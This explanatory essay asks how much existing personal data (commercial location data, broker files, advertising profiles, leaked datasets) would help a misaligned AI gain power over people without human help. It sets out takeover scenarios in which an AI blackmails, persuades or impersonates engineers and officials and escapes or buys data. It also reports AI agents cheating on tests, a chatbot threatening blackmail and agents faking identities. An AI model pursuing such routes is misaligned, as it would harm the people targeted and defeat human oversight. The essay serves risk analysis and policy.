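# How much power existing personal data would give a misaligned AI acting without human help

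## What does the question mean, and why would an AI want data about people?

Companies, governments and criminals hold detailed records about most people in rich countries. Phones log where their owners sleep and work, and advertising firms keep profiles of what people read and buy. Data brokers, which buy, infer and sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, offer addresses and relatives' names. Thieves have copied whole customer databases. Privacy law deals mostly with the harm that people and organisations can do with such records. Researchers who study advanced AI worry that an AI system might one day act against the people who built it and try to gain power over them. Neither field fully covers the question of how much the existing records would help such a system if nobody knowingly helped it.

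If personal data is what such an AI would most lack, then collecting and selling less of it would make the AI less likely to succeed, and privacy law would be part of AI safety. If human helpers matter far more, the usual reasons for privacy law would still apply, but it would do little to reduce this danger.

### The terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey for policymakers, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment comes in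 degrees. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned on common definitions, even though there would be no reason to fear it.

*Takeover* here means that AI systems work against human oversight and gain enough power that people can no longer correct or remove them. Much of the literature uses the term "loss of control" instead. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), writers who use that term typically mean takeover by capable, misaligned systems, though they often leave "control" undefined. The term can also cover a slower process, which is not included here, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them.

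*Leverage* is the increase in an AI's ability to make people or institutions act as it wants, or to stop them from acting against it. An AI is *unaided* when no person knowingly serves its aim. An AI that uses services open to any customer, such as a rented cloud server, is still unaided. A *human collaborator* is a person who acts for the AI, whether willing, paid, deceived or coerced. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs might recruit such people through deception, threats and promises.

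These last two definitions overlap. If an AI tricks a clerk into resetting a password, the AI counts as unaided because the clerk does not know whom he is serving, but the clerk still counts as a collaborator. The overlap matters because deceiving and coercing people are among the main things an AI could use personal data for. Data may be worth having partly because they help an AI gain collaborators, so it is hard to treat data and collaborators as alternatives.

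*Marginal value* is how much one more input, such as a dataset or a collaborator, raises the chance that a plan succeeds. It depends on what the AI already has. A second list of the same home addresses adds almost nothing to the first, and knowing an engineer's secret helps little if she has no authority over anything the AI needs.

### Why an AI might seek power, and information with it

The usual argument that an AI might seek power does not require it to be malicious or to have any particular aim. Some things help with nearly every aim. Staying in operation, for example, helps an AI whether it is trying to fetch coffee or make paperclips, and so do money and computing power. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts information among the things that increase an agent's power to achieve its goals.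 Data about people are a natural example. People can grant, block or undo most of what an AI might attempt, so knowing about them would be useful whatever the AI's aim. Saying that an AI "wants" something here means only that its behaviour steers towards it.

Philosophers disagree about how much the argument establishes. Thorstad separates claims that its defenders tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, and that intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. The second is harder to show, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he points out that it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Fears of takeover depend on a still stronger claim, that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad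 argues that the leading arguments do not establish it. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but he shows that the idea often predicts little about an agent whose final goals are unknown. He argues that it predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the AI's decision as a choice between its best "rogue" plan and its best alternative. The choice depends on how likely the plan is to succeed, how much the AI values what it would gain, how much it dislikes the steps along the way, how bad failure would be, and how content it is with carrying on as normal. Personal data would mainly affect the plan's chance of success. They might also open a route the AI found less objectionable, but they would not give it the desire for power.

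At least one experiment has found little spontaneous power-seeking by AI models in a plain setting. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models act as system administrators on isolated Linux machines and gave them 2,800 tasks in all. Other models acted as judges and flagged anything beyond what a task required, including unnecessary data collection. After correction against human ratings, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates don't simply reflect a failure to detect it. But the tasks were routine, such as creating a user account that could only read log files, so the result is only indirect evidence about records on people.

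An AI may not need grand ambitions to want personal data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that four AI companies were using internally in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest test tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this to training that rewards models for pushing aggressively at a problem, or at least for convincing people that they have solved it. A system with that habit might take whatever helps it finish a task, including personal data. Whether any AI would go on to attempt takeover remains open. The question here is how much existing records would help one that did.

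### Six uses of personal data

Most of the evidence on how such records can be used comes from human institutions. In January 2022 a panel of experts reported to Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, on what the agencies call commercially available information (ODNI 2022, made public in 2023). CBS News reported that the panel found such information can reveal people's private behaviour and social connections, and that someone could misuse it to ruin reputations and threaten safety. The panel had human users in mind, so applying its findings to an AI is an inference, though a small one for some of the uses below.

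The first use is *finding* people, which means learning where someone is or will be. According to a Wired article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The U.S. Is Openly Stockpiling Dirt on All Its Citizens*, a report said the government believed it could "persistently" track the phones of millions of Americans. An AI might want to know who works at the data centre that houses it, and when they are there.

*Identifying* people means attaching a name to a record that lacks one. According to the cybersecurity outlet Risky Business, a small Catholic publication used commercially available data to expose an American priest as a user of Grindr, a gay dating app, with no intelligence service involved.

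*Coercing* people means making them act through threats. The panel warned that sensitive insights could "facilitate blackmail, stalking, harassment, and public shaming". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a rogue AI could obtain blackmail material and use it to influence people. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". A blackmail threat has little force without a secret to reveal, which personal data could supply.

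*Persuading* someone takes a message that fits them, with no need for a threat. An AI might write to an official who is about to restrict it, and build the letter around a worry that his public posts reveal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts, one of whom thought programmers, chief executives and ministers were just as vulnerable as ordinary users, though this is an opinion and not a measurement. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) discusses an older argument that manipulating a handful of people could be enough for catastrophe if they hold positions of power. If that is right, detailed files on twenty such people could be more useful to an AI than thin profiles of twenty million people.

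An AI could also use someone's details to impersonate them. Unlike coercion and persuasion, this doesn't require any contact with the victim. The *International AI Safety Report* lists identity checks among the steps at which models failed when they tried to obtain cloud computing. That finding dates from February 2026 at the latest, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it describes. Still, it identifies a step where a real person's name, birth date and documents might help an AI succeed when its own skill was not enough.

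The last use is *foreseeing* what opponents will do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how authoritarian governments already use predictive analytics to pick out dissenters and act before opposition mobilises. An AI with similar tools might notice that a group of engineers had begun to meet more often, and guess that they were planning to shut it down.

### From data to leverage

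Personal data give an AI leverage only if it can get access to the records, analyse them well enough to learn something true about the right person, and act on what it has learned. Suppose an AI wants to stop an engineer from shutting it down. It might obtain location records, work out which phone is hers and discover that she visits a clinic she has told no one about. It would still have to reach her with a threat that she believes, and she would have to give in. If she told her employer instead, the attempt might hasten the shutdown.

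A plan of this kind works only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 90 per cent chance of getting the records, a 90 per cent chance of reading them correctly, and a 5 per cent chance of turning the result into what it wants. The plan then succeeds about 4 times in 100. Perfect access would raise that only to 4.5, while a way of acting that worked half the time would raise it to about 40. More data help most when lack of data is the main obstacle, so the inquiry has to begin with which records exist and whether an AI could get them, then turn to what it could work out from them, and only then to what it could make anyone do.

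*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans for any physical work, including running the industry that supplies its power and hardware.

### Four situations

Which link is weakest depends on where the AI stands, and four situations need separate treatment.

In one case, the AI runs *outside its developer's control with few resources*. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) models an agent that escapes its developer, for instance by copying itself out, and then accumulates computing power, money and labour. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests it might borrow the methods of rogue states, and points to North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. An AI in this position must buy or steal every record it uses while staying hidden.

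Another AI might already be *at work inside a company or agency*, where its job may give it access to personal data. A model that handles claims for an insurer is meant to read medical files, and the hard part would be using them for anything else unnoticed. METR studied this kind of system and concluded that in February and March 2026 agents inside AI companies plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The evidence is unusually direct because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but each company could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its private information. The two situations can also overlap, as when an authorised system begins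 to acquire resources outside the organisation.

For a *vastly superhuman AI*, there are only arguments to go on. Carlsmith discusses the extreme case in which such a system could easily take over by many different routes. He finds this disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but far from certain, because somewhat weaker AIs would already be in use and might help contain it. No single dataset is likely to be decisive for an AI with many routes to power. It might also infer from a few details what a weaker system would need a full record to learn. Both considerations suggest that withholding data would hinder such a system less than it would a weaker one.

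The remaining case is an AI that *has power and wants to keep it*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and lie detection among the developments that could help those in power entrench their views. Rulers have always depended on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automation weakens this check, and that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect. Both works are mainly about human rulers, but the same mechanism would help an AI keep power. An AI in that position could order new data collected, so today's records would matter mostly at the start.

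### What anyone has measured

Almost nobody has measured the whole question. The closest thing to a review of the wider field is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, in which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception, persuasion and self-replication. They judged that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the studies' quality, not an estimate of probability. No study scored high on whether its results would apply in the real world, and the models covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. Access to personal data is not one of the eight properties. The review also does not model how the properties would work together, as they would have to in a plan that involved getting access to data, analysing it and acting on it.

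Better experiments will not entirely close the gap. Uuk and colleagues observe that responsible research on the most dangerous properties may never reach high real-world validity. A full test here would mean giving a misaligned system real files on real people and letting it act on them. The answer therefore has to combine evidence from years of personal data use by stalkers, fraudsters, advertisers and police forces with experiments that test AI models on some of the individual steps. Inferring an AI's power from this evidence could overestimate it, because a human blackmailer has a body and a bank account that an AI may lack, or underestimate it, because an AI can read far more files than any blackmailer has time for.

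## What personal data already exist, and how are they collected and sold?

An AI that can read millions of personal files is still limited by the quality of the data in them. Companies compiled most of these files to sell advertising, check identities or judge credit. A list of likely customers can be wrong quite often and still be worth buying, but a plan aimed at one particular person needs more accurate data. Much of the data comes from phones, and following one phone through a day shows how it is collected.

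### One phone, one day

Suppose an engineer opens a free weather app that she has allowed to use her location for local forecasts. The app contains a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from another company that the developer added to show advertisements or count users. The SDK can use the app's location permission, so it reads the phone's coordinates and sends them to its maker with the time and the phone's *advertising ID*, a resettable code that lets companies link a phone's activity across apps.

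*These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker* (Sherman, 2025) describes several ways a user's coordinates could get from an app to a data broker. The app's developer might install a broker's SDK on purpose, or collect the coordinates itself and sell them. An SDK's maker might sell them without telling the developer, or another company might take them from an advertising auction. In the last two cases the developer may not know, which could explain why Tinder and Grindr denied any relationship with a broker whose stolen files listed them as sources.

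At lunch the engineer plays a free game that fills its advertising slot through an automatic auction called *real-time bidding*. According to EPIC's *What is Real Time Bidding*, a company that sells slots on behalf of apps passes data about the user to advertising exchanges, which broadcast it to possible buyers in a bid request. *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint against a data broker, lists what the request contains: the advertising ID, the time, the name of the app and the make of the phone, plus exact coordinates if location sharing is on. Technologists at the FTC noted that dozens of bidders may receive each request. Only the winner shows an advertisement, but few technical controls stop the other bidders from keeping the data.

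According to the complaint, Mobilewalla kept them even though the exchanges' terms forbade it. The company estimated that about 60 per cent of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from such auctions. These are a regulator's allegations, not a court's findings, but they draw heavily on the company's own emails, estimates and sales material.

*The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), a report by the campaign group Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), estimates that there are 747 broadcasts a day about the average American and 376 about the average European, or 178 trillion a year in all. Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the United States. ICCL relied on 30 days of industry figures from a confidential source, so outsiders cannot check them. It considers its estimates low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon. The American average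 also fits poorly with the report's total of 294 billion American broadcasts a day, which is nearly 900 per person for a population of roughly 330 million, so "hundreds a day" is a safer estimate than 747.

By evening, one broker may have two locations for the phone, one from the weather app and one from the game. Both carry the same advertising ID, so the broker can put them in order. After some weeks, the phone's usual location at night is probably the engineer's home, and its usual location on weekdays is probably her office. Venntel, a subsidiary of the broker Gravy Analytics, sold location data to government contractors and other public-sector customers. It told them that tracking one "VIP Device" for 90 days had revealed where its user slept and worked, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc.*

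A buyer can often learn the name behind an advertising ID with one purchase. Some brokers match advertising IDs to names and postal addresses, and Mobilewalla bought phone numbers already paired with advertising IDs. Brokers also supply data to one another. Sherman cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Mobilewalla was passing data from advertising auctions to Gravy. Gravy's customers could buy the raw location data, or draw a boundary around a building and get a list of the advertising IDs recorded inside it during a chosen period.

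### Commercial location data

A typical record in this trade contains an advertising ID, a latitude and longitude, and a time. Many records also include the app's name, the phone's model and its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

Gravy claimed to process 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, and Mobilewalla claimed 50 billion from 2.2 billion devices. Much less of the data Mobilewalla collected was useful for finding anyone. Mobilewalla estimated that it gathered more than 2 billion advertising IDs between January 2018 and June 2020, but the FTC put the number paired with precise locations at a little over 500 million. One person can account for several of these IDs, because buying a new phone or resetting the ID creates another.

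Journalists have provided the best outside check. Since 2024, the German news site netzpolitik.org, the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and partners in other countries have obtained files from brokers, many of them free samples for potential customers. *New data set reveals 40,000 apps behind location tracking* describes one sample, which covered a single day in the summer of 2024. It held 380 million locations for 47 million advertising IDs in 137 countries, or about eight locations per ID. The locations were precise for a minority of the 40,000 apps, but for most they were rough and appeared to come from IP addresses, which often reveal little more than a town or district. A phone in such a file therefore tends to appear as scattered points rather than a continuous track. ICCL's figures need the same caution, because the location in a broadcast may also be vague.

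The journalists found it hard to identify people from one day's data. But when they combined the sample with other files, they could identify and track people on a large scale. Some of those people confirmed that the data were theirs.

*All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* describes a later investigation, when the team had 13 billion records. The team examined 278 million locations from Belgium, covering a few weeks in 2024 and 2025, and found 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters, 756 in the European Parliament and 543 in NATO's headquarters. From these samples, it worked out the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions.

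Thousands of people work in those buildings, so the samples included only a minority of them. A paying customer would presumably see more. But data about *someone* inside an institution are much easier to get than data about the one person whose decision matters. An AI that could use any of several hundred officials would have a good chance of finding one in such a file, but a specific engineer it needed might be missing because she had turned off location sharing.

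Location data can mislead because a phone's measured position can be off by several metres, and by more indoors. Gravy told customers to expect coordinates with at least five decimal places, which corresponds to about one metre, and the FTC concluded that such a signal could identify the room a person was in. However, the number of decimals determines only how finely a position is recorded. Mobilewalla advertised a radius of 25 metres, which in a city can take in several buildings. Even an accurate position needs interpreting, since a phone that spends an hour at a cancer clinic might belong to a patient, a nurse or somebody who drove a friend there.

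How quickly the data become outdated depends on their use. For someone trying to intercept a moving person, a position is out of date within minutes, and Gravy's raw files ran only up to the previous 48 hours. Homes, workplaces and weekly habits change much more slowly. A file from last year may still show where someone will sleep tonight, which is one reason brokers keep old data. Gravy offered at least three years of history, and Mobilewalla advertised more than five. Heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market* reported that the newest of the European journalists' files dated from July 2025.

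Brokers and advertising companies hold most of these data, but copies have spread well beyond them. 404 Media's *Hackers Claim Massive Breach of Location Data Giant, Threaten to Leak Data* reports that agencies including parts of the US military, the IRS and the FBI have used the data.

### Broker files and people-search records

Other broker files identify people by name. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes files that may contain someone's addresses, birth date, phone numbers, email, relatives and employment, and sometimes health problems. Brokers compile them from public records, purchases, websites and other brokers. *People-search sites* sell part of this to anyone who looks up a name. The study counted 2,024 brokers by combining four US state registers with the lists of ten services that offer to remove people's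 records. The four registers together omitted 71.7 per cent of the brokers that the removal services covered.

Data brokers collectively cover most American adults. *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022) cites an earlier audit which found that several brokers together held data on 90 per cent of US Facebook users, and that at least 40 per cent of the attributes were wrong or out of date. The audit relied on about 200 volunteers who had installed a browser plug-in, so its sample may not have been typical.

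In a larger test that covered only age, Kaplan and colleagues gave Experian, a credit bureau that also sells marketing data, the names and addresses of 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina. They compared the ages Experian sold them with those on the voter roll. Experian's data were right to within a year for 64 per cent of white voters and 51 per cent of Hispanic voters. It had no confident match for 18 per cent of white voters and 27 per cent of Hispanic voters.

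*Recall* is the share of all targets that an attacker correctly identifies, and *precision* is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. For white voters, recall was 64 per cent. Experian's data were wrong for a further 17 per cent, so precision was about 79 per cent. For Hispanic voters, recall was 51 per cent and precision about 69 per cent. An attacker with a long list of acceptable targets can tolerate low recall, but low precision means threatening or impersonating the wrong person. Among Hispanic voters, Experian's data were right for only 32 per cent of those under 26, compared with 65 per cent of those over 54, so younger targets may be harder to look up.

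These voters were a fairly easy case, because the researchers supplied a current address along with each name. Searches based on less certain details mix people up more often. In a study by He and colleagues, 71 people subscribed to removal services and checked the records those services found. Only 41.1 per cent were about the subscriber. The rest often belonged to somebody else with the same name or birth date. That figure measures how accurately the services searched, not how many broker records are false, and most of the participants were students, who have had little time to accumulate records. But an AI that looked up a common name would also have to tell apart the people who share it.

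Some personal data go out of date faster than others. A birth date never changes and a list of siblings rarely does, but an address is outdated once the person moves, and a job title may be outdated after a promotion.

### Advertising profiles

Advertisers seldom need people's names because they can buy *audience segments*, which are lists of advertising IDs or browsers that supposedly belong to people with something in common. According to the FTC, Gravy offered more than 1,100 segments and claimed to have placed over 250 million advertising IDs in at least one. Its labels included "Women's Health", "Political Activist", "Likely Republican Voter" and "Blue Collar Worker". It also made custom lists, including one of people who had attended events about breast cancer and one of people who went to particular churches. Customers could ask for every label attached to a single phone. Experian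 sold estimates of household income and net worth.

Data brokers still sell inferences about people's health. The Star's *Your phone knows you’re at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (December 2026) reported that some brokers combine location with other data to infer people's illnesses, then sell the results to companies promoting unproven treatments.

Data brokers can use crude rules to label people. Gravy could label someone a stay-at-home parent because their phone had been at toy shops and children's events, a rule that could also mislabel someone who works in a toy shop. A Mobilewalla employee wrote in an email that the company inferred protesters' race partly from the places of worship they had visited.

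*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested such labels in Australia by comparing 19 brokers' segments with what survey panel members had reported about themselves. Only 42.3 per cent of the profiles labelled male belonged to men, while guessing would have been right about half the time. Labels for men aged 25 to 54 were right 24.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than picking internet users at random, which would have been right 26.5 per cent of the time.

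Labels for interests looked much better until Neumann and colleagues compared them with how common each interest was:

| Label | Correct | Share of Australians with the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The labels did contain information, but much of their apparent accuracy arose because so many people like sport and travel that even labels assigned at random would often be right. The best broker was right about gender 62.7 per cent of the time and the worst 25.7 per cent. Accuracy was lower in households with children, probably because several people shared a device.

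Part of the problem was the raw labels, which a skilled buyer could improve on. In a separate test, six advertising platforms chose their own data and websites to reach men aged 25 to 54, and 59 per cent of their advertisements reached them. An AI with access to many sources might likewise do better than any one broker's label. The study is also old and tested browser profiles. People share phones less often than family computers, so labels tied to phones may be more accurate.

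Neumann and colleagues did not test labels for illness, wealth or politics, which would matter more to a blackmailer or propagandist than an interest in travel. Labels for the rarer traits are likely to be less reliable, because when a trait is rare, even a fairly good rule flags mostly people who don't have it. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a certain illness, and a broker's rule correctly flags 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, the rule would flag 90 who are ill and 495 who are not, so only about 15 per cent of the labels would be right.

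Profiles also go out of date. If a broker correctly lists someone as pregnant, that will be wrong within a year, although political loyalties and chronic illnesses last longer. The profiles are held by advertising platforms, brokers, and the customers who have bought lists from them.

### Leaked datasets

Any kind of record can leak from the organisation that holds it. A *leaked dataset* contains whatever the organisation stored, which can range from little more than email addresses to records covering decades of someone's life.

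In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers backed by the Chinese state had taken detailed background files on more than 20 million people, including federal employees, applicants, people with security clearances, and their partners. American Affairs' *Data-Broke* quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, who said the files would stay useful until the people in them "age off" and added, "There's no fixing it." Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace in a day, a person's birth date, former addresses and family can't be replaced. As far as is publicly known, a government holds those files and they are not in general circulation, so a leak does not automatically make data available to everyone.

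Breaches also expose the data that brokers hold. *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), a congressional staff report from the Joint Economic Committee Minority, examined what broker breaches had cost Americans. *Hidden opt out pages and billions in losses* (2026) gives the report's figures for four of them: 147 million people at Equifax in 2017, 230 million at Exactis in 2018, 270 million at National Public Data in 2023 and 4 million at TransUnion in 2025. The total is 651 million, nearly twice the population of the United States, so many people must appear in more than one breach. An AI could use this overlap to compare two copies of a record or fill gaps in one from another.

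The Gravy breach leaked commercial location data. In early January 2025, hackers announced on a Russian forum that they had stolen the company's data and threatened to publish it. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, reported the breach to the Norwegian data protection authority on 4 January, according to TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked*. iDrop News' *Huge Data Breach Exposes Locations of Millions of Users* reported from the company's disclosure that someone had entered its cloud storage with a "misappropriated access key".

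The breach certainly happened, but estimates of its size vary. Kaspersky's *Geolocation data brokers* reports that a researcher who examined one fragment found about 30 million records, mostly from the first days of that month. CyberInsider cites another analyst who counted 10 million. One count of the apps involved was 3,455 and another was more than 15,000, perhaps because the analysts had different parts of the leak. The hackers claimed to have 10 terabytes of data, according to Kaspersky, or 17, according to Malwarebytes' *Massive breach at location data seller*. They were demanding a ransom, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Kaspersky estimated that 10 terabytes could hold more than 200 billion records, but this assumes that everything the hackers took resembled the fragment. At the end of January, Sherman wrote that it was still unclear whether the company had paid or whether more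 data would leak.

If the larger figure is right, it represents about twelve days of collection at the rate Gravy claimed. That would be enough to find many people's homes but not to reconstruct years of their lives.

The accuracy of a leaked dataset depends on where it came from. A personnel file that an applicant filled out for a security clearance was probably correct when it was stolen. A file stolen from a broker contains the broker's mistakes, and the stolen copy doesn't include any corrections the broker makes later.

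### How errors limit what the data can do

Errors accumulate when a plan depends on several facts. Suppose an AI needs a person's employer, home address and marital status, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, which is roughly the best accuracy the Facebook audit suggests. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 22 per cent. In practice errors probably cluster, so some people's files are mostly right and others' are mostly wrong.

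Checking one source against another would help if the sources are independent. If a phone's location at night matches the address on a voter roll, the match is good evidence because the two records have different origins. Two brokers listing the same address is weaker evidence, since both may have bought the same incorrect record.

| Class | Coverage | Freshness | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
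| Commercial location data | Hundreds of millions of phones, but often only a few points a day for each, and many people missing from any one file | Days old in bulk files; homes and routines stay useful for months or years | From a few metres to a whole town; the reason for a visit is a guess | Very high: home, workplace, clinics, worship and companions |
| Broker files and people-search records | Most US adults across all brokers; Kaplan and colleagues found no confident match for 18–27% at one | Birth dates and relatives last; addresses and jobs go out of date | Age right for 51–64% of voters in the same test; people with the same name cause confusion | Moderate to high: address, family, phone number and sometimes health |
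| Advertising profiles | Over 250 million advertising IDs at one broker, by its own claim | Months for life events, years for politics or chronic illness | Sometimes no better than chance for age and sex in the test by Neumann and colleagues; better for common interests | High if true: inferred illness, income, faith and politics |
| Leaked datasets | Hundreds of millions of people, but uneven and dependent on which organisations lost data | Fixed at the date of the leak; birth dates and family history last for life | As good or bad as the original source | From low (an email address) to extreme (a security-clearance file) |

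## Could an AI get these data without a person's help?

An AI could try to look up a person's records on a people-search site, buy them from a data broker, find a stolen copy, or use access given to it by an organisation that uses the records in its daily work. Some obstacles, such as a bank's identity check, are meant to stop human fraudsters and could also stop an AI. Others work only if the AI respects them, and a misaligned AI might not.

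### Looking people up

Much of what people-search sites hold is open to anyone with a web browser, and AI models can browse the web. In December 2025, journalists at Futurism, a technology news site, entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into Grok, xAI's chatbot, to see whether it would look them up (Dupré, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*). Grok returned a correct and current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a correct work address for four. In about a dozen other cases it gave details of somebody else, often a person with a similar name. It flatly refused only once. It frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names that the journalists had not asked for.

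Recall for current home addresses was therefore at least 30 per cent, but an AI that trusted every answer would often have had the wrong address. The figure is rough because the journalists tested only 33 names, which they chose themselves. It also comes from very short requests. Grok offered to refine its search if given more detail, and an AI that already knew someone's age or town could have narrowed the list.

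Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that the journalists' screenshots show a data broker listed as the source of at least some of the addresses. Grok was gathering information that brokers had already published. Dupré found it remarkably efficient at this because it appeared to check cluttered broker sites against social media, workplace pages and school records.

Three other leading chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, declined when Futurism's journalists made similar requests. In January 2026 Sherman asked those three and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find one. Gemini named several people-search sites straight away, while ChatGPT described the kinds of source and named sites only when he asked for a list. Sherman didn't ask about a particular person or try to talk the models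 out of refusing, so his comparison shows their default behaviour but gives little evidence of how easily a user could overcome their refusals.

Nothing in either test suggests that the chatbots that refused were less able than Grok to run the search. Their refusals protect people from a chatbot's users, but not from an AI that looks up an address for its own purposes. Training a model to refuse might also make it less inclined to look people up on its own initiative, but a misaligned AI is one whose training has already failed in some important way. The remaining obstacles are mostly outside the model. Some sites block automated visitors or charge for full records, and a developer that logs its models' searches might notice repeated searches for home addresses.

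Sherman also explains that to get an address from a paper record, someone had to know roughly where the person lived, go to a government building and ask for the file. An AI would have needed a human to do that. This obstacle has largely disappeared because data brokers have copied such records into searchable databases, where a name and an approximate age are often enough to find an address.

### Buying records

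According to Sherman, people-search brokers often sell a record for a few dollars or even cents, and rarely vet buyers seriously. Buying data in bulk can be harder. A seller may ask which company the buyer represents and what it wants the data for, and may set a minimum order that costs far more than a single record. It may also require a contract that limits how the buyer uses the data. A card payment or bank transfer can be traced to an account holder whose identity a bank has checked.

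Contracts are probably the weakest of these obstacles for an AI, because they deter buyers who have something to lose in court, and an AI with no legal identity has little to lose. They do not always restrain companies either, if the FTC is right that Mobilewalla kept auction data in breach of the exchanges' terms.

In the best-known test of brokers' identity checks, Sherman and other researchers at Duke University bought data on US military personnel in 2023 for as little as 12 cents a record. The sellers did little to find out who the buyers were. The purchases are evidence of weak vetting at that time, before the United States restricted sales of such data to foreign adversaries. The free samples that brokers gave the European journalists are more recent evidence. But the researchers and journalists were people, who could take a phone call from a salesperson or show a passport if asked.

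Software has made it easier for an AI to carry out a purchase of personal records. Some sellers now offer interfaces designed for AI agents, and consumer agents can make purchases through accounts their users have connected. An AI that misused such an account would not have to pass an identity check, because the user would already have passed it. But the purchase would appear on the user's statement, where a large one would be hard to miss.

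An AI with no such account would have to find money and a way to pay. METR analysed this problem in 2024 as part of a study of "rogue replication", in which escaped agents earn money, acquire computing power and copy themselves. It found no decisive barrier to future agents doing this on a large scale if they were capable enough. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested seven leading models on *RepliBench*, which splits replication into 20 groups of tasks and uses simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of them in their hardest form.

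The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simplified version of banks' identity checks, which required a convincing photograph of a made-up person with a matching identity document. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". It expected this to change, because better image generators had come out after the test. The result is now more than a year old, so it is better evidence of which step was difficult in 2025 than of what today's models can do.

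More recently, agents have attempted this kind of deception without being told to. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity test created fake online identities to win over a real person, who saw through the attempt.

AI agents have been poor at making money. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to earn as much as it could. It earned nothing in any of four runs. Another AI, put in charge of a shop in San Francisco, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Both episodes date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. But an AI hardly needs business skill to buy personal data. The $5,000 that Opus 4.7 started with would buy about 41,000 records at 12 cents each, if the seller accepted an order of that size. An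 AI that needed files on twenty officials would spend very little.

### Leaked and poorly secured data

A leaked dataset has no seller who can insist on a contract or an identity check. Once copies are circulating, neither the organisation that lost the data nor the police can recover them all. An AI would still have to find a copy, check that it was genuine and search files that may be very large and badly organised. It would find no copy if the thieves had kept the data to themselves, as seems to have happened with the US personnel files.

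An AI could also try to steal data that have not yet leaked. Even intelligence agencies have trouble keeping intruders out. In *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, DiMolfetta (November 2026) reported a breach that one person familiar with the matter confirmed. A second person said the disruption was over and had not reached classified systems. Commercial data are generally unclassified when agencies buy them, so they may be stored on systems with weaker protection than those that hold classified data.

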